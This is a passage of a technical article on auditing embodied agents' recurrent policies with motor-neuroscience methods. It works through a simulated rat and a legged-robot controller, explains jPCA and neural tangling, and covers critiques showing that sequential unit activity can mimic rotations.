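# Auditing an embodied agent's policy with the dynamical-systems methods of motor neuroscience

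## What an audit of a policy asks, and what motor neuroscience offers

An embodied agent is a trained system that senses and acts through a body, such as a robot or a simulated animal. Its policy is the network that turns what the agent senses, and any memory it keeps, into actions. An audit tests a stated claim about a policy in a way that could show the claim is false. Motor neuroscience, the study of how nervous systems produce movement, is one source of such tests. Since the 2000s, many motor neuroscientists have treated the joint activity of a population of neurons as a single point moving through a space and looked for the rules that govern its motion. The same analysis works on artificial networks, and researchers have applied it to networks that control simulated animals, legged robots and robot arms.

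### A simulated rat and its training

*Deep Neuroethology of a Virtual Rodent* (Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues, 2019) introduces an agent that is a good running example. Its body, modelled in a physics simulator, matches the measurements of laboratory rats and has 38 controllable degrees of freedom. The agent receives 64-by-64-pixel colour images from a camera on its head, along with its joint angles and speeds, the positions and speeds of the tendons that move its body, contact at its paws, and its body's orientation and acceleration.

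The rat has four tasks. It earns reward for running at a target speed along a corridor with gaps in the floor, for each blue orb it collects in a maze, and for its distance from the centre of a hilly bowl. In the fourth task, it must touch a ball with a forepaw and touch it again 800 ± 100 milliseconds later. The network receives no task label, so it can identify the task only from its sensory input, mainly the camera.

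Two small networks condense the camera image and the body signals and pass the results to a core. The core is a recurrent network, which carries memory because its activity at each step feeds into its activity at the next. Its output goes to one or more further recurrent layers, which also receive the body signals directly and produce the actions. Merel and colleagues call these last layers the policy layers, but the policy in the wider sense is the whole chain from camera to joints.

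This network learned to jump by reinforcement learning, that is, from reward rather than from demonstrations. As the agent acts, a second output of the network, the critic, learns to estimate how much reward is still to come from the present situation. Training then adjusts the weights to make actions more likely if they turned out better than the critic estimated. In the rat, the critic's errors train the core. The policy layers read the core's activity, but their own training signal does not flow back into it. The bowl task was harder to learn than the others, so Merel and colleagues first trained a specialist network on it and used that network as a weak teacher for the general one.

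A high score doesn't show how the network earned it. In the two-tap task, a network could meet the 800-millisecond mark by tracking elapsed time in its activity and tapping when the time is up. It could also start a fixed sequence of movements that happens to last 800 milliseconds, in which case the timing depends on the body. Both strategies earn the same reward, but they would produce different behavior if someone changed the weight of the paw.

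### Four claims and how each could fail

An auditor could test many claims about this animal. Four of them cover most of what people want to know about a policy, and each is harder to establish than the one before.

| Claim | Example in the simulated rat | It passes if | It fails if |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network tracks a certain variable | The core carries the time since the first tap | A simple readout, fitted on some trials, recovers the time on others, and does so better than readouts from body posture alone or from an untrained network | The comparison readouts do as well |
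| One part carries the task and another the movement | While the rat runs, core activity differs between corridor and maze, and activity in the last layer does not | The pattern holds when speed and posture match | Matching the movements removes the difference, or both parts differ equally |
| That activity causes the behaviour | Silencing certain core units spoils the approach to the ball and leaves running intact | The predicted change follows, and silencing as many units at random does not produce it | The behaviour survives, or everything degrades together |
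| The behaviour serves a certain goal | The rat in the maze is after blue orbs, as opposed to unexplored corners | The claim predicts what the agent does in new settings where rival goals call for different behaviour | A rival goal predicts it as well or better |

Recordings are enough to test the claim about tracking. Testing the claim about task and movement requires recordings from several tasks that share a movement, which can be hard to find because an agent tends to move differently in different tasks. To test the claim about causation, the auditor has to intervene on the network, because a variable can be readable from the core without affecting what the rat does. Elapsed time, for instance, might be readable there only because the body's posture changes as time passes. Testing the claim about a goal also requires new environments, and a pass rules out only the alternatives that the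 auditor thought to include.

*Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026), a study of policies trained by reward, argues against giving a policy a single grade. It describes a policy by six separate checks, each with its own quantity to estimate, and holds that passing one does not justify assuming the policy would pass another. The four claims here also need separate evidence. An auditor who can read out elapsed time cleanly has shown that the policy tracks it, but needs a different experiment to support a claim about causes.

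The column of failures matters as much as the column of passes. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that a claim about a network's inner workings helps find faults only if evidence could disprove it. It calls for a stable unit to intervene on, predictable effects from intervening, and clear criteria for success or failure. Many popular displays of network activity redescribe the behaviour without making a claim that could be disproved.

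Comparing a trained network with an untrained one guards against the common mistake of treating a signal as learned when it would be present without training. In any recurrent network that receives sensory input from a moving body, activity changes during a trial, whatever the weights, and a readout can often estimate time from it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends testing every explanation against explicit nulls of this sort: networks of the same architecture with random weights, shuffled labels, or checkpoints from partway through training. The test needs only 20 random draws before it can reach p < 0.05, since its smallest possible p-value is then 1/21.

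### From single neurons to the population state

Physiologists who recorded from the motor cortex, the strip of brain that sends commands towards the muscles, began with the claim about tracking. They asked what each neuron represents. Wang, Chen and Cui (2022), in *From Parametric Representation to Dynamical System*, trace the classic answer to reaching experiments of the 1980s, which related a neuron's firing rate D to the direction of the reach by a cosine:

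D = b + a cos(θ − PD)

Here b is the neuron's baseline rate, a is the depth of the modulation, θ is the direction of movement, and PD is the neuron's preferred direction, for which it fires most. Each neuron can be represented by an arrow along its preferred direction, scaled by how far its firing departs from baseline. The sum of these arrows points close to where the hand is going, and brain-machine interfaces have relied on this.

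Individual neurons fitted the scheme less well. Their preferred directions shifted with the arm's posture and load, and over the course of a single reach. Some neurons favoured one direction while the animal prepared to move and the opposite direction while it moved. Physiologists could keep the formula by adding variables, but Wang and colleagues observe that this made the descriptions more complicated without making them generalise.

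The alternative was to ask how the activity of the whole population at one moment leads to its activity at the next. Vyas, Golub and colleagues (2020), in *Computation Through Neural Population Dynamics*, write this as

dx/dt = f(x, u)

The symbol x is the population state, which is the activity of all recorded units at one moment, treated as a point in a space with one axis per unit. If three neurons fire one, two and zero spikes within ten milliseconds, the state is the point (1, 2, 0). The term dx/dt is the direction and speed of that point's movement. The input u is any signal from outside the circuit, such as from the eyes or another brain area. The function f gives dx/dt for each state and input, and it depends on how the neurons connect and how each one responds.

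A pendulum obeys an equation of the same form. Its state is two numbers, position and velocity. They trace a loop when plotted against each other, because the velocity peaks as the bob passes the middle and falls to zero at the ends of the swing. A pendulum released from a different height follows a different loop under the same f. A push with a finger is an input u. Someone who knows the starting state, f and the pushes can work out the motion.

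The new equation changes what counts as an explanation of a neuron's firing. The older view explains it by some feature of the movement at that moment, while the newer view explains it by the neural population's state an instant earlier. On the newer view, some neurons may represent nothing outside the brain and may only help produce the population's next state.

A recurrent policy already has this form, with steps in place of continuous time. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the update as h(t+1) = f(h(t), o(t)), where h is the network's internal activity and o is what the agent observes. The change in h from one step to the next corresponds to dx/dt, and o corresponds to u. Unlike the push of someone else's finger on a pendulum, u here depends on earlier values of x, because the agent's actions alter what it observes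 next. Li and colleagues therefore treat the network and its surroundings as one system with a joint state.

A space with a hundred axes is impossible to draw and awkward to analyse, so researchers usually reduce it with principal component analysis. The method treats the recorded states as a cloud of points and finds the straight line along which the cloud is most spread out, then the line at right angles to the first that captures the most remaining spread, and so on. Each line is a weighted mixture of all the units. Because neurons in one circuit tend to vary together, a few lines often capture most of the spread. Vyas and colleagues report that ten to twenty dimensions can stand in for a hundred neurons with a loss of perhaps 5% of the variance.

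Spread measures size, though, and a small pattern may matter more to behaviour than a large one. *Spontaneous brain-wide rotational dynamics constrain cue-evoked behavior* (2026) illustrates how an analysis based on spread can miss a plane in which activity rotates steadily, if the largest fluctuations lie at right angles to that plane. Vyas and colleagues treat plots of the first two or three components as a guide to intuition, but say any quantitative analysis should keep enough dimensions to capture nearly all the variance.

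### Preparation as a starting point

If the equation is right, the movement depends a good deal on the state at its start. Experimenters can study this starting state by having a monkey see a target, hold still until a go cue, and then reach. In the task Churchland and Cunningham describe in *A Dynamical Basis Set for Generating Reaches*, the hand starts to move about 300 milliseconds after the cue, and the reach can take less than 200. *The equilibrium point hypothesis revisited* (2026) recounts that neurons in motor and premotor cortex already change their firing during the wait, in ways that correlate with the direction, extent and speed of the coming movement.

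On the dynamical reading, this preparatory activity sets the initial state, like the height from which the pendulum is released, and a neuron's preferences before and during movement need not agree. Another reading is that preparatory activity is a weak version of the movement command, which grows until it crosses a threshold. A neuron that favours rightward reaches during the wait should then also favour them during the reach. In the recordings, the correlation between neurons' preferences before and during movement averages close to zero.

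Preparatory activity also occurs when monkeys reach almost automatically, so waiting alone does not explain it. *Conservation of preparatory neural events in monkey motor cortex* compared these reaches with ones made on a cue or at a moment the monkeys chose. For each direction of reach, the preparatory state was similar in all three cases. In the automatic reaches, preparation preceded movement by only a few tens of milliseconds, which is too short for deliberation but fits a mechanical role in setting up the network that issues the command.

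### The reaching study of 2012

Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues published the dynamical view's best-known result in *Neural population dynamics during reaching* (2012). They recorded from the motor and premotor cortex of four monkeys and analysed nine data sets, each covering 27 to 108 kinds of reach, called conditions. Two monkeys made straight reaches at different distances and speeds. The other two also reached around barriers, curving the hand clockwise in some conditions and anticlockwise in others. The experimenters averaged each neuron's firing rate over many repetitions of the same reach.

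They reduced each data set to its first six principal components and then applied a new method, jPCA, which finds the planes in which the population state rotates most strongly. In the 200 milliseconds after activity left the prepared state, the population state rotated in the same direction in every condition of a data set, including reaches to opposite sides and reaches that curved opposite ways. Over the whole movement, the oscillation lasted about 1 to 1.5 cycles. The rotation's starting angle and radius followed from the prepared state.

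A single plane captured 28% of the variance on average, and two or three planes rotating at different frequencies together captured 50 to 70%. Rotation was therefore a large part of the activity, but not all of it. Averaging over trials also left doubt about whether the pattern exists in any single reach. More recently, *Spontaneous brain-wide rotational dynamics constrain cue-evoked behavior* recovered rotations from unaveraged activity in both macaque and human motor cortex, using a method designed for single trials.

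The rotation of the neural state in an abstract plane suggests a generator of movement because several other explanations fail. The reaches were not rhythmic, so the rotation does not simply copy the hand's path. A copy would also turn in opposite directions for clockwise and anticlockwise reaches, which the neural state did not do. Churchland and colleagues also simulated one population of neurons that follow the hand's velocity and another that follow a mixture of position, velocity, acceleration and jerk. Neither population rotated consistently, and neither did the recorded muscle activity. Feedback from the moving arm cannot explain the start of the rotation, because the hand does not move for roughly the first 150 milliseconds.

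Reach speed provided a sharper test, since most theories of motor cortex predict that activity unfolds faster when the arm moves faster. In the two monkeys that made instructed fast and slow reaches, activity traced a larger circle during the fast reaches but rotated slightly more slowly. The rotation speed was 8.8 radians per second for fast reaches and 9.8 for slow ones in one monkey, and 12.2 and 13.5 in the other.

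Churchland and colleagues then built a small model to show how such rotations could be useful. The model has two rotations, which ran at 2.8 and 0.3 cycles per second for one data set. Their frequencies stay fixed, and the prepared state sets only the size and starting phase of each. Adding the two oscillations reproduced the activity of the deltoid, a shoulder muscle, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 across data sets. Such a circuit could produce many different reaches from one rule by starting each reach from a different state. The fit shows that the scheme would work, but not that the cortex uses it, because the sizes and phases were fitted separately for every reach. Churchland and colleagues also say that the result need not mean that cortex controls muscles directly.

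Researchers still disagree about what the rotations do. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* states the rival interpretation in its title, while *Decoding Neural Population Dynamics through Robotic Analog* (2026) proposes that the rotations drive the part of a movement perpendicular to the target direction.

### What an artificial network adds

Much of the dispute persists because neuroscientists can record only part of the system. The largest of the nine data sets held 218 units, a tiny sample of the neurons in that part of the cortex. The experimenters did not measure the inputs from other areas, and they had to estimate f from the motion of x. According to Vyas and colleagues, a biological circuit is also hard to run on new inputs, so researchers often train an artificial recurrent network to imitate it and study that network instead.

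An auditor of an artificial policy can examine the network itself. For each version of their simulated rat, Merel and colleagues logged the body's movements, the computed forces, the sensory inputs and the activity of units in the core and policy layers, over 25 trials of each task. They also knew every connection, every source of randomness and the objective used to train each part, so they could check whether methods from neuroscience recovered facts they already knew. In *Embodied sensorimotor control*, Almani, Lazzari and colleagues (2025) see the same advantage in simulated bodies generally, because all observations and motor outputs can be inspected. An auditor can save the state of the network and body halfway through a jump, change one unit, and rerun the jump from that instant. A physical robot's network can be inspected just as fully, but the robot and its surroundings can't be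 returned to exactly the same state.

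## Recording the network and measuring rotations and tangling

An auditor who can log every unit still has to decide which activity to analyse and how to prepare it, and these decisions can change the result. Rush, Jayaram and Humbert (2023) provide an example network in *From Data-Fitting to Discovery*. They used reinforcement learning to train it to control a simulated ANYmal, a four-legged robot. At each time step the network receives 176 numbers: the body's speed and orientation, the angles and speeds of 12 joints, 140 depth measurements, and the target walking velocity. Two ordinary layers process these numbers and pass the result to a recurrent layer of 128 cells, from which the network computes 12 joint torques.

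### Choosing what to record

The choice of layers to record depends on the claim. To test whether the network generates the rhythm of walking or passes on one from its sensory input, the auditor needs the layer that carries memory and, for comparison, one that does not. Rush and colleagues compared the recurrent cells with the torques, which they treated as counterparts of motor cortex and muscle, respectively.

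Rush and colleagues' recurrent layer is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which carries two sets of numbers, the cell state and the hidden state, from one step to the next. They focused on the cell state, but the next step depends on both, so two moments with the same cell state can be followed by different states. Logging both and analysing them together is safer.

Many high-performing robot controllers have no recurrent layer and instead receive a stack of recent observations or a clock signal. Activity in such a network can still trace a loop as the robot walks, but the network computes each state only from its current input. A rule that predicts the network's next state from its present one therefore describes the robot and its surroundings as much as the network.

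Recording every unit is easy in a network of ANYmal's size, since a hundred simulated robots walking for ten seconds at 50 steps per second produce only 6.4 million cell values. In a much larger network, a sample of units may be enough. In *Leveraging neural dynamics to extend functional lifetime of brain-machine interfaces* (2017), Kao, Ryu and Shenoy had two monkeys move a cursor by brain activity alone. They fitted the population's dynamics to recordings from all the electrodes, then simulated the loss of about 60% of them. The monkeys reached 19.4 and 13.9 targets per minute with a decoder that kept the old dynamics, but only 6.0 and 8.0 with one that estimated the dynamics again from the surviving electrodes. The same dynamics seem to describe large and small samples, but a small sample gives a poor estimate of them. An auditor who records only a sample of units should check that several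 random samples yield the same rotation frequencies.

The log should also include the inputs, the actions and the state of the body at every step. The auditor uses the body's state to align trials and confirm that movements matched. The inputs later help determine whether a rhythm starts in the network or reaches it as feedback from the legs.

Conditions should take the network through different states without changing the hypothesized rule. With a single condition, the state traces only one path, which many different rules can fit. Opposite movements are especially useful because a signal that copies the movement should reverse with it. Rush and colleagues had the robot walk forwards and backwards, walk left and right, and turn left and right. In a separate experiment, it walked forwards at seven speeds.

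It also helps to include a case where the answer is known. Besides reaching monkeys, Churchland and colleagues analysed the isolated nervous system of a leech producing its swimming rhythm and the motor cortex of a monkey walking on a treadmill. They found the expected rotations in both, but none when the monkey stood still.

### Preparing the data

The first step is to align the trials. Churchland and colleagues aligned the monkeys' reaches to the start of movement and sampled the neural activity every 10 milliseconds. Rhythmic movements are harder to align because small differences in pace add up. If a monkey turns a pedal seven times, a trial that is 5% faster than usual and one that is 5% slower will be more than half a cycle apart by the end, and averaging them flattens the rhythm.

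One remedy is to stretch or compress each trial until the limb positions coincide. Saxena, Russo and colleagues (2022), in *Motor cortex activity across movement speeds is predicted by network-level strategies*, did this for monkeys turning a hand pedal, and dropped any cycle whose duration would have changed by more than 15%. They computed firing rates first, so this changed the timing of the rates but not their values. Rush and colleagues used a simpler method with their robot. They started each cycle when the front right foot left the ground, found the most common cycle length in each condition, and averaged the cycles of that length. This gives clean averages but leaves out the unusual steps, which may matter most to an auditor.

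Stretching is safe only within a single condition, because giving slow and fast walking the same duration would erase the speed difference that later measurements depend on.

The auditor next scales the units, because principal component analysis favors those with the largest variance. A neuron whose rate varies over 100 spikes per second has 25 times the variance of a similar neuron that varies over 20. Motor physiologists usually divide each neuron's activity by its range plus a small constant, often 5 spikes per second. This scales a range of 100 to 0.95 and a range of 5 to 0.5, so strong neurons count about equally and weak ones count less. Rush and colleagues instead gave every unit the same variance, so a nearly silent unit counts as much as the most active one. For an artificial network, a reasonable constant is a small fraction of a typical unit's range. If the result depends on the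 choice, the auditor should report that.

A more contentious step is to subtract the average across conditions at each moment. In motor cortex, much of the change in neural activity just before a movement is the same whichever movement follows, and reflects when the animal moves. Churchland and colleagues subtracted this shared part. Without the subtraction, they often found similar rotations in every condition, which in effect gave them only one view of the process when they wanted many.

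The argument for subtracting the average across conditions is weaker for rhythmic movement. If a robot walks at seven speeds and the auditor aligns the cycles by phase, the average across speeds contains most of the walking rhythm, so subtracting it removes most of what the auditor wants to measure. The network's next state also depends on its whole current state, and what remains after subtraction is not a state the network was ever in. Subtraction can also change how likely the analysis is to report a false rotation. It is therefore sensible to run jPCA both with and without subtraction, and to measure tangling without it.

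The last step is to reduce the data to a few principal components. Churchland and colleagues kept at most six, which they considered conservative, because a search through a hundred dimensions could find a rotation that accounts for very little of the activity. Many neurons strongly share any pattern that jPCA finds within the top six components. A small rotation can lie outside those six, so the fit is worth repeating with more components.

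### Fitting a rotation

jPCA starts from a simplified version of the equation for population dynamics, with no input and a linear rule:

dx/dt = Mx

Here x is the six-dimensional population state and M is a six-by-six matrix. To estimate dx/dt, the auditor subtracts each state from the next and divides by the time step. The auditor then uses ordinary linear regression to find the M that best predicts the rates of change from the states, across all times and conditions. M has 36 free entries, so it can describe any mixture of growth, decay, stretching and rotation.

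The second fit allows only rotation. It replaces M with a skew-symmetric matrix S, in which each entry is the negative of its mirror image across the diagonal. The diagonal is therefore zero, which leaves 15 free parameters. The product xᵀSx equals its own negative, so it is zero, and the change Sx is always at right angles to the state x. The state therefore circles the origin at a constant distance.

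To find the best S, put all the states side by side as the columns of a matrix X, and their rates of change as the columns of a matrix V. The least-squares solution satisfies

SC + CS = VXᵀ − XVᵀ, where C = XXᵀ

This equation is linear in S and has exactly one solution as long as the states vary along all six dimensions. If they vary equally in every direction, S is (M − Mᵀ)/2, the skew-symmetric part of M.

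The eigenvalues of S come in imaginary pairs, ±iω. Each pair corresponds to a plane in which the state rotates at ω radians per second, or ω/2π turns per second. Six dimensions give three such planes at right angles to one another, and jPCA uses the one with the largest ω. The two eigenvectors of that pair, v₁ and v₂, are complex, but v₁ + v₂ and i(v₁ − v₂) are real and span the plane. Projecting every state onto those two directions produces the swirling plots jPCA is known for.

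Two further numbers show how much the rotation matters. The first is the share of the variance that lies in the plane. Churchland and colleagues found 28% in their best plane, close to the 29% in the second and third principal components combined, so the rotation was a large pattern that had been hard to see. The second is the fit of S divided by the fit of M, where a matrix's fit is the share of the squared rate of change that it predicts. M always fits at least as well as S, because the candidates for M include the skew-symmetric matrices. S fit nearly as well as M in the reaching monkeys, but not in the simulated neurons that followed the hand's velocity.

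### A worked example with two units

Suppose a network has two units and its activity follows

M = [[−5, −12.57], [12.57, −5]]

At the state (1, 0), the first unit's activity falls at 5 per second while the second's rises at 12.57 per second. The eigenvalues are −5 ± 12.57i. The imaginary part, 12.57, gives a rotation rate of 12.57/2π = 2 turns per second. The real part, −5, makes the state shrink as e^(−5t), so 8% of its original size is left after one full turn, which takes half a second.

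M splits into a part that only shrinks the state and a part that only rotates it:

M = [[−5, 0], [0, −5]] + [[0, −12.57], [12.57, 0]]

The second part is the S that jPCA finds. For a state of length 1, the squared rate of change is 5² + 12.57² = 25 + 158 = 183. M explains all of it, and S explains 158/183, or 86%.

The real activity has nearly died out after one turn, although that score could suggest an almost steady rotation. S predicts a circle that goes on forever, so all of the decay is in the missing 14%. The angle between the state and its rate of change shows the decay. It is 90 degrees for pure rotation and 0 for pure growth, and here it is 112. Churchland and colleagues plotted this angle for every time and condition, and an auditor should do the same and report the eigenvalues of M next to those of S.

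The ratio of the two fits can also be high when both are poor, so both fits belong in the report. If M explains 20% of the change and S explains 18%, the ratio is 90%, even though the method's best linear fit leaves 80% of the change unexplained.

The equation that jPCA fits also has no term for the input. If a robot's legs swing twice a second and their joint angles feed into the network, the network's activity can rotate twice a second even if the network has no rhythm of its own. jPCA would give the same result for a network that generated the rhythm itself.

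Many policies run at only 50 steps per second, which is too few for jPCA to measure fast rotations accurately. A steady rotation at 2 turns per second moves through 14 degrees per step, and jPCA recovers it almost exactly. At 10 turns per second it moves through 72 degrees per step, and the difference between successive states cuts across the circle instead of following it. The fit then gives 7.6 turns per second and a false decay, and the skew-symmetric matrix S explains only 65% of the change. Fitting each difference to the average of the two states, instead of the earlier state, removes the false decay. The true angle per step is then 2 arctan(ωΔt/2), where ω is the fitted speed in radians per second and Δt is the time step in seconds.

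### Tangling

jPCA looks for one kind of motion and assumes a linear rule. Abigail Russo and colleagues introduced a measure in 2018 that assumes only that the rule is smooth. If a network's present state determines what happens next, two nearly identical states should change in nearly the same way. Tangling measures how badly a recording violates this:

Q(t) = max over t' of |x'(t) − x'(t')|² / (|x(t) − x(t')|² + e)

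Here x' is the rate of change of the population state, and t' runs over every moment in every condition. The numerator is large when the state is moving in different directions at the two moments, and the denominator is small when the two states are close together. The constant e keeps the ratio finite when the states coincide, and is usually a tenth of the average squared size of x. Q(t) is therefore high if, at any other moment, the network was in almost the same state but moving in a different direction.

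Suppose a rule f gives the rate of change at each state of a network without input, and f changes by at most L per unit of distance between states. The numerator of Q(t) is then at most L² times the squared distance, so Q(t) cannot exceed L². If Q(t) is 400, L must be at least 20, which means f is steep somewhere. A steep rule is fragile because a little noise moves the state to one where the rate of change is quite different.

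Suppose two signals follow cos(t) and sin(2t), tracing a figure of eight. The path passes through the centre in two different directions, so no smooth rule without input can produce it. The numerator there is 4 and e is 0.1, so Q is 40. If the network adds a third signal, sin(t), the two passes through the centre separate and Q at that moment falls to about 9, though a plot of only the first two signals still shows the figure of eight. For comparison, a circle traced at the same pace has a Q just under 1.

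In this way a network can send out a tangled command while keeping its own activity untangled. Russo and colleagues trained networks to produce the figure of eight with more or less of the third signal, and found that the less tangled networks tolerated more noise.

This constraint doesn't apply to muscles, because they are driven by commands from outside. For example, the biceps and triceps may tense together at two different moments, but the biceps relaxes next in one case and the triceps in the other. So if motor cortex generates its own pattern, its activity should be less tangled than that of the muscles it helps control.

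### Evidence from cycling monkeys

Russo and colleagues tested this prediction on two monkeys that turned a hand pedal forwards or backwards, over five distances and from two starting positions. They recorded 103 motor cortex neurons in one monkey and 109 in the other, along with arm and shoulder muscles, and computed the tangling of neural and muscle activity in eight dimensions each. Motor cortex activity was less tangled than muscle activity at 99.9% of moments in one monkey and 96.6% in the other. In the two leading dimensions, the path of muscle activity rotated the other way when the monkey pedalled backwards, but the path of motor cortex activity did not. Tangling was higher in visual cortex and in somatosensory cortex, which receives signals from the limb, than in motor cortex.

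In a more demanding test, Russo and colleagues tried to predict the cortical activity without using the cortical recordings. They started with the recorded muscle activity and used a computer to alter the signals to reduce tangling, while keeping the muscle activity readable from them. The signals became more like the cortical recordings and developed nearly circular paths, which usually turned the same way for both directions of pedalling.

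The largest signals in a controller are not necessarily its commands. In the monkeys, the dimension that carried a given muscle's activity had roughly a tenth the variance of each of the two leading components. *Cortical sculpting of a rhythmic motor program* (2025) reports a similar pattern in animals stepping over obstacles, where the largest signal in motor cortex tracked the approaching obstacle and did not resemble a motor command. An auditor who looks only at a policy's leading components may miss the signals that drive movement.

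Saxena and colleagues extended the work to eight pedalling speeds, from about 0.8 to 2.1 turns per second. They first trained 100 small recurrent networks to produce the monkeys' muscle activity, with a constant input that set the speed. In each of the 96 that succeeded, activity followed an ellipse at every speed, and the ellipses for different speeds were stacked like rings. The networks' activity was far less tangled than the muscle activity they produced.

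The monkeys' cortex had the same arrangement. The direction that separated the speeds accounted for less than 5% of the variance, but that separation kept tangling low. When Saxena and colleagues built artificial data in which every speed used the same path, tangling rose because the same state had to change at several different rates.

The stack of rings depends on the input. When each speed had its own unrelated input, the networks still had low tangling, but the paths for neighbouring speeds were not clearly related. A policy may therefore control speed well without having a stack of rings.

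Low tangling is also not always desirable. When a new target appears, the input should push a good controller's state in a new direction, whatever the state was before. Saxena and colleagues suggest this may explain why motor cortex has low tangling during reaching but not during grasping, which may need steadier guidance from the rest of the brain.

Low tangling also does not show that an area drives the movement. *Motor cortex signals for each arm are mixed across hemispheres and neurons* (2019) found low tangling on both sides of the brain during cycling with one arm, including the side that does not drive that arm. Likewise, an artificial layer will have low tangling if it merely receives a clock signal, or if its activity changes slowly, because slow change keeps the numerator of Q small. Comparisons between layers are fair only if they use the same conditions, time step and smoothing.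 Adding conditions can only raise Q, because Q is a maximum over all moments.

### Two early applications to trained controllers

*Dynamical Motor Control Learned with Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient* (Shi, Sun and Li, 2018) applied jPCA to a controller that had learned by trial and error. The controller was a recurrent network of 100 units that moved a simulated arm with two joints and six muscles. The reward penalised distance from the target at the end of the reach and muscle effort throughout it. At the first of 25 steps, the network received the starting position, the target and the type of force acting on the arm. It received no further input.

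After training, the arm made fairly straight reaches in 16 directions, and jPCA found that the network's activity rotated the same way for all of them. In Shi and colleagues' example, the leading eigenvalues were ±0.138i per step, or 0.022 turns per step. The leading plane captured 52% of the variance on average, nearly twice the share in the monkeys. The target set the starting angle and size of the rotation, as the prepared state does in motor cortex.

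Shi and colleagues took this as support for the dynamical view of motor cortex, but their design settled much of the question in advance, because a network that receives no input after the first step has to generate the rest of its activity itself, with or without rotations. At 0.022 turns per step, the state also covers little more than half a turn in a whole reach, which is hard to distinguish from a simple curve. The study shows that jPCA can be run unmodified on a reward-trained policy, but it could not show how feedback from the body's movements affects the network, because this controller received none.

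Rush and colleagues closed that gap with their walking robot. For each pair of opposite movements, they recorded 100 simulated robots per condition for ten seconds. The robots walked forward, backward or sideways at 2 metres per second, or turned at 0.25 radians per second while walking forward. In every comparison, the recurrent cells' activity was less tangled than the torques. During forward walking, the cells' activity traced a nearly circular path, while the torques traced a figure of eight with two sharp bends.

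As the commanded speed rose from 0.8 to 2 metres per second, the cells' loops grew and moved apart. They formed a stack much like the one in the cycling monkeys, but the stack became clear only after Rush and colleagues searched the third to twelfth components for the direction that best separated the speeds.

Unlike in the monkeys, the rotation in the robot's recurrent cells reversed when the robot reversed direction. The rotation in the torques also reversed. Tangling stayed low because the forward and backward loops lay in separate regions of the space. An auditor who required a good controller to rotate in the same direction for both movements would have rejected this one, although it walked well. A version of the robot that received its own last action as an extra input had higher tangling.

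Two things besides training could contribute to the gap in tangling between cells and torques. Rush and colleagues computed tangling from all 128 cells and all 12 torques, and a path has more room to avoid passing close to itself in 128 dimensions than in 12. Russo and colleagues had guarded against this by using eight dimensions for both cortex and muscle. LSTM cells are also built to hold their values over time, which tends to lower tangling even before training. An auditor could check the first factor by reducing the cells and torques to the same number of components, and the second by feeding the recorded observations to an untrained copy of the network and measuring its tangling.

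Rush and colleagues also gave one robot a sudden push during forward walking. Its recurrent activity left the loop and returned within one or two strides, so they concluded that the loop was a stable limit cycle, a closed path to which activity returns after a small disturbance. But the push moved the body, which changed the network's sensory input. The recovery therefore shows that the robot and its network are stable together, but not that the network would return to the loop by itself.

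## Checking that a rotation is more than units peaking in sequence

When units peak one after another in a repeatable order, the population state can trace loops that look like rotations in jPCA, whether or not the network generates the pattern itself.

The simplest case has two units. The activity of one follows cos(t) and the activity of the other follows sin(t), so the sine unit peaks a quarter of a cycle after the cosine unit. Plotting one against the other gives a circle. The direction of turning is the sign of

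j = x₁ · dx₂/dt − x₂ · dx₁/dt

where x₁ and x₂ are the two activities. This quantity is positive when the state turns anticlockwise around the origin, negative when it turns clockwise, and zero when it moves straight towards or away from the origin. For the cosine and sine units it equals 1 at every moment.

Units don't need to oscillate for this to happen. Suppose each unit has a single bell-shaped bump of activity with standard deviation s, and the second unit's bump comes d seconds after the first's. Then j = x₁x₂d/s², which is positive throughout. Changing the heights of the bumps changes the size and shape of the loop but not its direction. The state would therefore turn the same way in ten conditions with different pairs of heights, even though the two units are unconnected and may only receive the same input at different delays. If d is zero, the state moves out along a straight line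 and back.

When a network does generate a rotation, its units also peak in sequence if they respond most strongly at different angles. Finding a sequence therefore doesn't disprove the dynamical account, but it does mean the auditor needs evidence beyond the loop.

### The reanalysis of the reaching data

Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings of rotation*, looked for a sequence in one of the data sets from the 2012 reaching study. The data set held 218 neurons and 108 conditions, with one trial-averaged trace for each neuron in each condition. They averaged each neuron's traces over all conditions and sorted the neurons by when this average peaked. A wave of activity ran through the sorted population, and the order persisted, with some jitter, in individual conditions. When they split the neurons into early,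 middle and late thirds and plotted each group's average activity against the others', the curves resembled the circles that jPCA produces.

They then simulated 218 neurons and 108 conditions with no motor features. Each neuron produced a bell-shaped bump, with a random height between 0.2 and 1.2 in each condition, and peaked 1 millisecond after the neuron before it. jPCA returned noise from these data, but it returned circles when the sequence started at 50 milliseconds in half the conditions and at 200 milliseconds in the rest. When all the neurons peaked at the same time, jPCA returned no circles, even with varied onsets.

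jPCA failed on the unvaried wave because its default settings subtract the average across conditions. When every condition contains nearly the same wave, subtraction removes the wave and leaves the random differences in height. Lebedev and colleagues call such data ill-conditioned for jPCA. With two onset times, subtraction leaves half the difference between the early and late waves in one group of conditions, and its mirror image in the other. Both remainders sweep through the neurons in the same order, so they turn the same way from opposite sides of the plane. An auditor can get the same picture from a policy with a fixed sequence if it merely reacts later in some conditions than in others.

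Lebedev and colleagues also shuffled the recorded conditions independently for each neuron. The leading principal components still traced curves, and so did jPCA without the subtraction. Default jPCA returned noise until they delayed half of the shuffled conditions by 100 milliseconds. They concluded that jPCA does little more than show the lags between neurons, which could come from direct connections, common input or successive stages of processing. They argue that combining neurons from different monkeys would also produce rotations, even though no circuit connects those neurons.

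The shuffling result supports a narrower conclusion, that the recordings contain a sequence common to all the reaches. Shuffling leaves each neuron's average across conditions unchanged, so the curves that survive can come from that shared average. Delaying half the conditions turns the shared wave into a difference between conditions, which subtracting the average can't remove. A different test is needed to show whether the differences between reaches have a rotational structure of their own.

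### A tuning model and a permutation test

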